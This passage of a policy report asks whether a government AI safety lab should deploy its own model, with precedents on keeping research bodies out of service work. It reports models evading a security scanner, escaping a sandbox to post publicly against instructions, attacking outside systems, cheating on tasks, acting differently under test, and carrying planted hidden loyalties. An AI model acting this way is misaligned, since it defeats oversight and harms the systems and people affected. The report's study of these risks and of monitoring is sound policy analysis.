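| PLLuM in mObywatel | 4, since December 2025 | Yes, with a prototype in the first project | Partly; the app belongs to the state, and NASK leads work on the model |
| PLLuM assistant for officials | 2, since July 2026 | Yes, under the 2025 grant | No; NASK develops and tests it |
| South Korean company models | 3 and 4, by May 2026 | Yes | Yes; companies build and public bodies deploy |
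| TAIDE | 0 for the builder; open release in 2024 | Yes, as one of several uses | Yes, where others run copies |
| Apertus | 0 for the builder; open release in 2025 | As one possibility among many | Yes, from its release |
| KazLLM | 0 for the builder; handed over in December 2024 | Yes, in general terms | Yes; Astana Hub holds a licence |
| Gervásio chatbot | 0, with a public demonstration | As an experiment only | No; the university runs it |

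## What deployment would do to the safety research

Supporters of deployment think a safety lab would learn things from real users that it can't learn from experiments. Critics think deployment would make the lab a supplier that can no longer judge other suppliers fairly. Both sides have to argue from companies' experience and from disputes over who should test AI.

### Learning from real use

AI companies have long argued that gradual release makes models safer. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes that caution to an older belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump. By 2025 OpenAI saw progress as continuous, so it expected to make each new system safer by learning from how people used the last one. It calls this iterative deployment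 and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought a company statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so gradual release didn't originally require much confidence that a model was safe. The burden of proof would matter to a government lab too. Its director could seldom refuse to lend a model to another department if refusing required proof that the model was dangerous.

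OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a more detailed example, involving a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways the usual tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and many existing controls checked only single steps.

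OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, but it had little reason to invent the original failures.

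### Inspection and the public option

A publicly built model would also be easier to inspect than one bought from a company. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only ask the model questions, like most outside auditors, failed. If officials are going to use an assistant anyway, one whose builders can show an auditor everything may be safer.

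Other supporters focus on what citizens should get for their money. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have campaigned for a public option in AI. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares such an option to public roads and the postal service. Companies could still sell their own models, but to win customers they would have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethics.

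Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) calls for a model that Canada would build and fund for Canadians. Citizens would have a say in how the builders used copyrighted work, who got access when demand exceeded capacity, and whether the police could use the model. The essay's main example is Switzerland's Apertus, which it describes as a year or two behind the leading commercial models but more than adequate for most purposes. On this view, a government that kept a capable model inside a laboratory would be withholding something taxpayers had already paid for.

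Finally, users might keep the lab from being closed, because officials would protest if they lost their assistant. A supporter of deployment could therefore accept some damage to the research to help the lab survive. AISI's funding has grown without any such users, which is evidence against this argument.

### How much of this needs outside users

OpenAI's own staff discovered the failures of its long-running model, which corresponds to stage 1. The case therefore supports letting a lab's researchers use their model under close monitoring, but it gives little reason to offer the model to other departments.

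The need to observe rare failures is a better argument for wider use. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A lab would need about 100,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs at a rate of three per 100,000. Forty officials making 20 requests a day would produce that many replies in 125 working days, while 200,000 officials making requests at the same rate would produce them in about 12 minutes of an eight-hour day.

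But the same failure would then occur about 120 times a day until someone noticed and fixed it. Such failures are also hard to notice, since NASK learned of its public assistant's errors mainly from users.

A lab may be able to find some of these failures without users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, July 2026) tests a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The team took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

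For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. The models were also less likely to suspect a test than in traditional evaluations, which matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

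The method was much less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it beat a simple forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, a form of cheating that it expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but that occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, especially when the model used outside tools. The simulation is therefore least reliable for tool-using agents, which would worry a safety lab most.

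The researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The predictions were weaker but still useful, so a government lab could run similar tests without users of its own. Conversations with civil servants might not help the lab much more than WildChat, because many would contain confidential documents that researchers had no right to read. OpenAI's team left out business customers' conversations and used only those of people who had given permission.

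Inspecting a model doesn't require users either, because auditors can examine its weights and training data in a laboratory. If officials want an assistant that outsiders can inspect, a department can run an open model such as Apertus.

Even some supporters of public AI would divide the work among several bodies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public bodies if they fail financially, but separating research from serving users. Congress would oversee the research much as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities could run the computers that serve users. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends coordinating several organizations rather than building one public system from top to bottom. It also recommends fully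 open models, public computing and investment in skilled people.

The Ash Center at Harvard, by contrast, wants the federal government to build the capacity to "create, evaluate, and deploy" public AI. The argument for public AI is a good reason to have a public service, but it does little to justify having the safety lab run it, because a government could give each of those three jobs to a different agency.

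### Where the harms would begin

Some of the possible harms start as soon as a lab has a model, while others depend on how many people use it. The table shows the earliest stage at which each would probably matter and separates known facts from predictions about a safety lab.

| Possible harm | Earliest stage | What is known | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches outside systems | 0 | Companies' models did so in 2026 before public release | A government lab's model could do the same |
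| The lab judges its own model too kindly | 1, but mainly from 2 | The US executive tests models that it also buys and uses | Having users would soften the lab's findings |
| Companies restrict access to their models | 2, with more risk at 3 and 4 | AISI depends on voluntary access and missed a model in 2026 | A company would restrict access because the lab was a rival |
| Staff move from research to support | 2, but mainly from 3 | Outside work reportedly took staff from US national laboratories' main tasks | An AI lab would lose a similar or larger share |
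| Training follows users' wishes | 3 | Government assistants have lost out to commercial products | The lab would change its training to keep users |
| A failure damages the lab's authority | 2 inside government, 4 in public | Public assistants make mistakes | People would then trust the lab's tests less |

### The lab as judge of its own model

A lab that only studies its model can publish a fault in it as a research result. Once other departments rely on the model, the same fault may force the lab to interrupt their work. The researcher who reports it creates trouble for colleagues, and the director has to explain it to a minister. The findings could suffer even if nobody hides anything, because the lab could test the model less often or describe a serious fault as a minor one.

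Governments already face similar conflicts when they invest in AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government can't credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without clear barriers between the roles. A state that owns part of a company may be less willing to investigate it. Kalash would put any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, outside the ministries that regulate, buy or deploy AI, and would keep government purchasing open to competitors.

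*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) makes a similar objection to a proposal for the US government to take half the stock of leading AI companies. Sanders and Schneier think the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's large stakes in oil companies have discouraged Norway's government from acting on climate change and have not made the companies greener. They favour a public model because it has no share price to protect. But it would still have a budget and a minister who had announced it, so the conflict of interest might be weaker without disappearing.

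Dillingham and colleagues warn that CAISI and the other US government bodies able to test frontier models all belong to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for a hidden bias towards a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the administration. Companies also depend on the executive for export licences and contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each.

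Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent team to test the models government uses. The experiments they describe show that developers can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and that auditors may miss it, but they don't show that any administration has ordered one. If a government lab also trained the model, the executive would not need a company's cooperation to plant a hidden loyalty.

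The lab could reply that companies already test their own models and sometimes publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did. It could also ask a foreign institute to check its work, since AISI and CAISI have already tested a Chinese model together. This would help most if the outside testers received the weights and could publish without the lab's permission. Congress took a more drastic step in 1974, when it split the US Atomic Energy Commission to address a larger conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear energy.

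A lab without users can still lose its independence. CAISI deploys no model, yet its informal reporting to the White House has led critics to fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A popular assistant could also bring a lab prominence and money at the risk of its independence, and the lab would also have a product to defend.

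### Access to companies' models

AISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, which guarantee little. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

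The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's reported request that month to withhold new models from AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had reportedly reversed course, and developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

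This dispute was about national security, not competition from AISI. A rival product would give companies a commercial reason to be careful about what they share. Before a launch, a tester can learn what a new model does well, where it fails and how its safeguards work. A company might not want to show this to a lab that was competing for the same government users. It could send the model a week later or answer fewer questions without ending the agreement, and the lab might never know what it had missed.

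OpenAI's agreement with NASK is some evidence against this fear, and companies benefit from a respected tester's approval. But a frontier model serving the whole British civil service could replace contracts worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The lab could set up a legal barrier between its testers and its service team, though companies would have to believe it worked.

Parliament could also require companies to give the lab access to their models, but that might not help if the American government told a company to refuse. A lab that lost access would have less to study apart from its own model, which would make it more dependent on the service that had caused the loss.

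### Staff and the aims of training

Serving users creates work that has little to do with research. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five full-time people once holidays are included. Keeping a security analyst on the same schedule would take another five. Together they would be nearly a tenth of the technical staff at a lab like AISI, which has a little over 100, not counting anyone who handles complaints. A service that ran only in office hours would need fewer people, and a pilot could need only part of one engineer's week.

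Ministers could pay for extra staff to run the service as a separate team, which would reduce the conflict described by the two-task model. Some conflict would remain, because the people who trained the AI may be the only ones who can explain a strange failure. Some of the service work would also be useful research. OpenAI had to keep adjusting its new monitor so that it interrupted fewer harmless tasks, and a safety lab could learn a lot from doing the same. It would learn much less from dealing with password problems and late-night outages.

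The effect on training could be harder to reverse. To keep its users, the lab would have to devote more of its computing to general ability, including the persistence that made OpenAI's model hard to contain. This pressure would be weak in a pilot, which can use the same model throughout, but a permanent service would need the lab to keep improving the model.

Supporters of public AI reply that a public model doesn't have to lead the field. Apertus is useful despite being behind, and Sieker and colleagues advise against simply competing with commercial laboratories. But Sanders and Schneier also want the public model to set a standard that companies must meet. It would have to be strong to put much pressure on them, and keeping it strong would take frequent retraining, since Schneier and Sanders say frontier models lose their value within months. A safety lab already needs fairly capable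 models for its research, so having users would add to the existing pressure to keep its models capable.

### Mistakes in public

If the lab's assistant gave someone wrong advice about benefits, newspapers could report that the government's AI safety experts had built an unsafe AI. The criticism would be partly unfair, because a mistake about benefits is weak evidence of whether the lab can find dangerous flaws in another model. But a company whose product had just failed one of the lab's tests could use the mistake to cast doubt on the result. No safety lab has been through this, so any estimate of the damage is a guess.

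A lab might even gain respect by reporting its own failures quickly and withdrawing the model. This would be easiest in a pilot whose users knew it was an experiment. With a public service, the lab would have to weigh its reputation for honesty against thousands of people's need for answers that day.

A public chatbot would also force the lab to decide what to do about dangerous users. In their Canadian essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders recount that OpenAI had flagged violent conversations by the person behind a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees wanted to alert the police, but the company refused. They think democratic institutions should settle how to handle such cases. But if a safety lab ran the chatbot, its staff might have to scan citizens' conversations and choose which to report. AISI already works with the security agencies, so many people would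 probably suspect it of watching them even if it followed strict rules.

### Failures before any release

Several incidents in 2026 involved models that had not yet been released to the public. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, its long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then made the public submission.

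The submission contained only a better training method, and OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, and an Anthropic model that another company was testing also used the idea and credited its source. If the model that made the submission had published something dangerous, OpenAI would have closed the page too late.

Other incidents were more serious. The model that attacked Hugging Face in July was also being tested. Mint reports that models under test targeted systems including an Australian government website. A government lab could learn a lot from studying such behaviour, but it would also risk causing it. If AISI's own model broke into another country's systems, the British government would have to explain an attack its safety researchers had started by accident.

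Keeping a model in the laboratory does not guarantee safety, but lending it to other departments would make it harder to contain. Researchers can give an experimental agent fake files and disconnect it from the internet, but an agent that helps a ministry needs real documents and a working email account. It would already have some of the access that a sandboxed model could get only by breaking out.

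## Rules that keep a research lab from becoming a service provider

Governments have kept research bodies out of service work by limiting which jobs those bodies accept, how they use their equipment or how they spend their money, and sometimes by giving the service to another organization. Nobody wrote these rules for AI models, and several of them failed when someone influential wanted an exception.

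### Limits on the work a lab may accept

Some of the most detailed rules cover America's federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as Los Alamos and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A university, non-profit or company runs each centre. An FFRDC can see confidential data from the government and its suppliers, which could give it an unfair advantage over private firms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, therefore restricts what other work an FFRDC can do.

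*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets an FFRDC work for agencies other than its sponsor, the agency that funds and oversees it, only when private firms can't supply the work. The sponsor and the centre also need a written agreement, which under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* must state the centre's purpose, ban it from competing with private firms for federal contracts, and specify whether it can take outside work at all. The agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor must review the centre before renewing the agreement.

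Changing a centre's basic purpose takes more effort. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of these rules, requires the sponsor to check that no existing source can meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, invite comments and get the agency head's approval. A sponsor that followed these steps would pass the test for an open decision.

The rewrite also made the rule on competition stricter. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the old text called competition through privileged access "not the Government's intent", while the new text forbids it. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the rewritten FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), but it is not yet a final rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports that the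 government took comments on the research section until 19 October 2026.

The main weakness of these rules is that the people who want the work often decide whether it is allowed. A job qualifies if it fits the centre's purpose, mission, general scope or "special competency". A centre known for its skill with language models could claim that almost any chatbot fits its special competency. The Energy Department's contract clause for its laboratories, reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbids them to use privileged access to compete but lets them accept outside work under a separate programme. Despite restrictions of this kind, the laboratories' full-cost work for customers grew in the 1990s.

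### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for the Commerce Department. The center would develop ways to measure AI models, support international standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full version to an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

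The lab would experiment mainly on models that others had trained, and might build smaller ones from scratch. This would do more than any regulation to keep it from becoming a service provider, because few officials would want to use a small research model. But its staff would know how to run large computers and could probably turn an open-weight model into an assistant within weeks.

If the Labor Department asked the laboratory for an AI assistant, the laboratory would have to refuse, because companies already supply assistants to federal agencies. A request from Commerce's own staff would be harder to turn down, because the test of private availability applies only to agencies other than the sponsor. Commerce has tens of thousands of employees, so the laboratory could end up running a large service with no customers outside the department.

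The assistant would still have to fit the laboratory's purpose, but an official could stretch two of the proposed tasks to cover it: promoting the adoption of American AI and helping to train a workforce to use AI tools. The sponsoring agreement could prevent this by excluding any model for ordinary office work, including Commerce's own. The FAR also bars FFRDCs from "quantity production" unless legislation authorises it, but it is unclear whether answering a million questions a day would count.

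The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns that FFRDCs expand beyond their missions and that agencies don't consider alternatives carefully enough when they renew contracts. It expects Commerce to publish at least three notices before founding the laboratory, as the older rules required. The rewritten rules require only one notice, so critics would have fewer chances to notice a change of purpose. Under the Federation's memo, CAISI would judge the laboratory's work, which would be awkward if CAISI's staff had come to rely on the laboratory's assistant.

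A British government could write similar limits into AISI's founding documents. The limits would hold up fairly well against everyday demand from officials, because commercial assistants are easy to buy. They would be much weaker against sovereign-AI ambitions, because after an order like the one in June 2026, a lab could argue that private firms no longer supplied the service.

### Limits on use, and the handover of NSFNET

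The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reserved the backbone of its network, NSFNET, for open research and education. NSFNET opened in 1986 to connect researchers to supercomputer centres, and its backbone, the long-distance links between regional networks, became the core of the early internet. Under NSF's acceptable-use policy, a company's scientists could use the backbone for scholarly work, but the company could not use it to run its business.

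The policy was hard to enforce because routers can't distinguish a physicist's data from a sales order. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, got an early exception to connect MCI Mail, a commercial email service, as an experiment. He later said the permission was for one year. The link opened in 1989, and rival email companies soon wanted the same permission.

NSF paid Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to run the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. In 1990 the three formed a non-profit company, ANS, which later sold commercial access over the same lines. Rival network companies complained that public money was helping a competitor, and Congress held a hearing in March 1992. That October it changed the law so that NSF could support networks that were also used substantially for other purposes, if those uses tended to improve the networks for research and education.

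Congress loosened the rule openly, but only after the exceptions had begun. The condition it set was reasonable because paying customers helped finance faster links that scientists could also use. Officials with free accounts on a safety lab's model, however, would use chips that could otherwise run experiments, without paying for new ones.

NSF then stopped running a general network by shutting down the backbone in April 1995, when more than 50,000 networks were connected. Commercial carriers took over the traffic. NSF gave regional networks shrinking subsidies while they switched suppliers, and it paid for a separate high-speed network for research. CERN had given up its work on the Web a few months earlier.

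A safety lab could likewise hand a popular assistant to a department or company and keep its own machines for experiments. Users would keep their tool, which answers the complaint that withdrawing would waste the money already spent. But the handover should make someone responsible for improving the model, which KazLLM's handover did not do.

### Dividing the promoter from the judge

A 1954 law told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and also to regulate it. In 1961 the Commission gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but both sides still answered to the same commissioners, which did not satisfy critics. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some scientists from the Commission's own laboratories doubted that its safety rules were strict enough.

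Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the development of new technology. The law also gave the NRC its own research office, so that it would not have to rely entirely on findings from those promoting nuclear power.

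Attitudes changed more slowly, because much of the NRC's staff came from the old Commission. After the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced some of the NRC's practices. Pressure to promote nuclear power returned openly in 2024, when Congress told the NRC to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the technology's benefits.

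For AI, the equivalent would be to put safety testing in one body and the government's assistant in another. Ministers who wanted a service could then ask the second body, and the testers would have no product to defend. Britain separated the two in 2023, but one minister is now responsible for both AISI and the AI Taskforce. This resembles the American arrangement of 1961, which had separate staffs under the same leadership.

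### Conditions and expiry dates on money

American agencies must spend each appropriation on its stated purpose, but people can disagree about what a purpose such as "AI safety" covers. Legislators can be more specific by funding research while forbidding deployment. Congress did this in February 2003 with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for finding terrorists by searching large collections of personal data. A spending law prohibited agencies from deploying the system without specific authorisation, with exceptions for foreign intelligence and military operations abroad.

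Congress ended most of the programme's funding that September but again made an exception for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the research had continued under new names at an office linked to the National Security Agency. Any condition on a safety lab's funding should therefore cover every version of the model, regardless of its name or who runs it.

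For years, Congress also used its annual defence spending acts to cap the staff-years that the Pentagon could buy from its FFRDCs. The cap for fiscal 2014 was 5,750. Such a cap directly restrains the kind of director Niskanen described, but it would do little to limit an AI service, because a model can serve thousands more people with hardly any extra staff.

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, though renewal can become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

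Under the British Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, significant new services generally need a specific law to authorise them, unless they are initiatives lasting no more than two years, such as pilots. A public chatbot might need such a law, but an assistant for officials probably would not, because departments can usually buy their own office systems as ordinary administration.

Limits on a lab can also lapse when the regulations behind them expire. Requirements in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) with no basis in statute are to expire after five years, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) describes a public review of the rules at least every four years. The limits on outside work by federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) seem to rest mainly on regulation, so an administration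 that wanted a public lab to run services might be able to drop them at a review. Congress would have to vote to remove a limit written into statute.

### Four rules for a safety lab's model

A government could combine these restraints into four rules for a model its safety lab trained. The wording in the table is only a starting point.

| Rule | Possible wording | Pressure it answers | Easiest way round it |
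|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only purpose in statute | The lab may run the model only to study AI behaviour and risks | The lab's wish to expand | Call every service an experiment |
| Cap on users | No more than 500 people outside the lab may use the model, directly or through other software | Demand from officials | Connect one account to a system that thousands use |
| No promised uptime | The lab may stop the model at any time without giving a reason | Users' growing dependence | Never stop it |
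| Published decision by an outsider | No new stage or extension may begin before the decision and its reasons are public | Ministers' sovereign-AI ambitions | Declare an emergency |

None of the four rules fully deals with the lab's need to justify its budget. To address that, the finance ministry would have to follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice and leave user numbers and hours saved out of its assessment of the lab.

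The lab also needs to practice the uptime rule. If the model runs without interruption for a year, people will plan their work around it regardless of the terms of use. In every pilot, the lab could switch the model off for a few days without warning. This would remind users to keep another tool and show the lab who had stopped doing so.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers a possible design for the outside decision. The paper considers a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking, without arguing for or against one. It recommends a board of technical experts whose binding powers Congress would set by law. Staff would have to convince the board that a model was safe before using it, even inside the project, and again before giving it access to more systems or data.

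The board could approve some internal uses and refuse others. Decisions that were hard to reverse would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have one team check that staff followed the safety procedures, and another team, separate from the people managing the risk, estimate how much risk remained. The board's members could be chosen like those of the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. For that body, the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party.

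These checkpoints would suit a safety lab, but they don't determine the lab's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, so it might rightly approve an office assistant as safe even if running the assistant would ruin the lab's research. Someone else has to decide whether the lab should take on the task, and that person should not be responsible for getting officials to use AI. In Britain, this would rule out the AI minister.

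### A pilot with 500 officials

Suppose a safety lab under these rules has trained a capable model, and the welfare ministry asks for a six-month pilot with 500 officials who draft replies to benefit claimants. Computing power would not be an obstacle, because 500 people making 20 requests a day each would need about one chip during working hours, by the earlier estimate for a civil-service assistant.

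Under the research-only rule, the lab has to name something it wants to learn, and it chooses to measure how often the model invents a benefit rule. The officials would produce 10,000 replies a day, so by the earlier calculation ten working days would probably be enough to find a mistake that occurs three times in 100,000 replies. Finding one that occurs once in a million would take about 300 working days. The lab could justify a pilot of almost any length by looking for rarer mistakes, so it should fix the question and the number of replies in advance.

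The 500 officials get named accounts, and the ministry agrees to keep its existing software. A Treasury minister publishes the approval, including the research question and the end date. The pilot starts in January, and the accounts are set to close automatically on 30 June.

In May, the ministry asks to keep the assistant until September because a change in benefit rules has created a backlog. The lab answered its research question in January, but running the assistant on one chip costs little, and refusing would delay people's payments. If the director can grant the extension alone, the experiment becomes a service that day, even though the number of users stays the same.

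In September the ministry connects the assistant to its casework software, and 5,000 staff begin to rely on letters drafted through the 500 accounts. Someone in the ministry starts answering staff questions about the assistant. The ministry stops paying for its old software in the next budget. A researcher who wanted to retrain the model would now have to interrupt benefit payments, although nobody decided that the lab should run part of the welfare system.

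The rules have to make the lab stop running its model for the ministry in May. An extension should require a new research question and another published decision by the Treasury minister. If the lab has nothing left to learn, the ministry can return to its old software or find another operator. A few extra weeks might be sensible for an orderly handover, but only if the approval names who will take over.

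Losing access to foreign models again would be harder to handle, because ministers could reasonably want to skip the notice and raise the cap. Emergency permission could expire after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. Officials who wanted to keep the assistant would then have to make their case in public while the emergency was still recent.

### An elected government's right to use the model

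These rules are open to a democratic objection, because voters choose the government but not the director of a laboratory. If the public has paid $300 million for a model that could help people get their benefits sooner, a law that keeps it in the laboratory may put researchers' preferences ahead of claimants' needs. A rule written for today's model might also make little sense for a safer one five years later.

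A rule requiring a new act of Parliament for each stage of deployment would still let the government deploy the model openly. Parliament can move quickly when ministers think something is urgent, and it passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. But ministers would seldom spend parliamentary time on a pilot with 500 officials, so for ordinary requests the rule would come close to a ban.

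A lighter procedure would address much of the objection. The statute could let a minister approve small pilots by published notice and require both Houses to vote on an order for anything larger. Each order should name the users and cap their number. The 1965 act that opened Harwell to outside work set no such limit, and the work grew far beyond its first small projects.

Rules that are too strict might also encourage concealment. Ministers who can't get permission for a useful service may run it through a body that the rules don't cover, as happened when some of the Total Information Awareness research moved to another office. They have less reason to do this if they can get a public answer within a month.

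### Warning signs

Outsiders rarely see the emails in which two directors agree to extend a pilot, but they can compare the lab's public documents from year to year. Each sign below has a possible innocent explanation, so one sign alone is weak evidence of drift.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User counts or hours saved among the lab's achievements | Annual reports and budget requests | The figures are for free testing software such as Inspect |
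| Jobs for help-desk staff, product managers or on-call engineers | Government job advertisements | The lab's own researchers need support |
| A pilot that has passed its end date | Transparency notices and parliamentary answers | The lab is still analysing the results |
| Payments from other departments | Accounts and contract notices | They are buying safety tests |
| A promised level of uptime | Terms of use and agreements between departments | It applies only to a testing platform |

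User counts are the easiest sign to follow, but labs tend to publish them late, once they are proud of the number. Job advertisements may come earlier, because a lab needs support staff before it can offer reliable support. It helps to record how many researchers and support staff the lab has when it trains its model. If it starts with 100 researchers and two support staff, and three years later has the same charter and 100 researchers but 15 support staff, its work has probably changed.

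Legislators can ask for facts the lab might not volunteer, such as what share of its chips is used to handle outside users' requests. They could also ask when the lab last switched the model off for an experiment, and how many departments complained.
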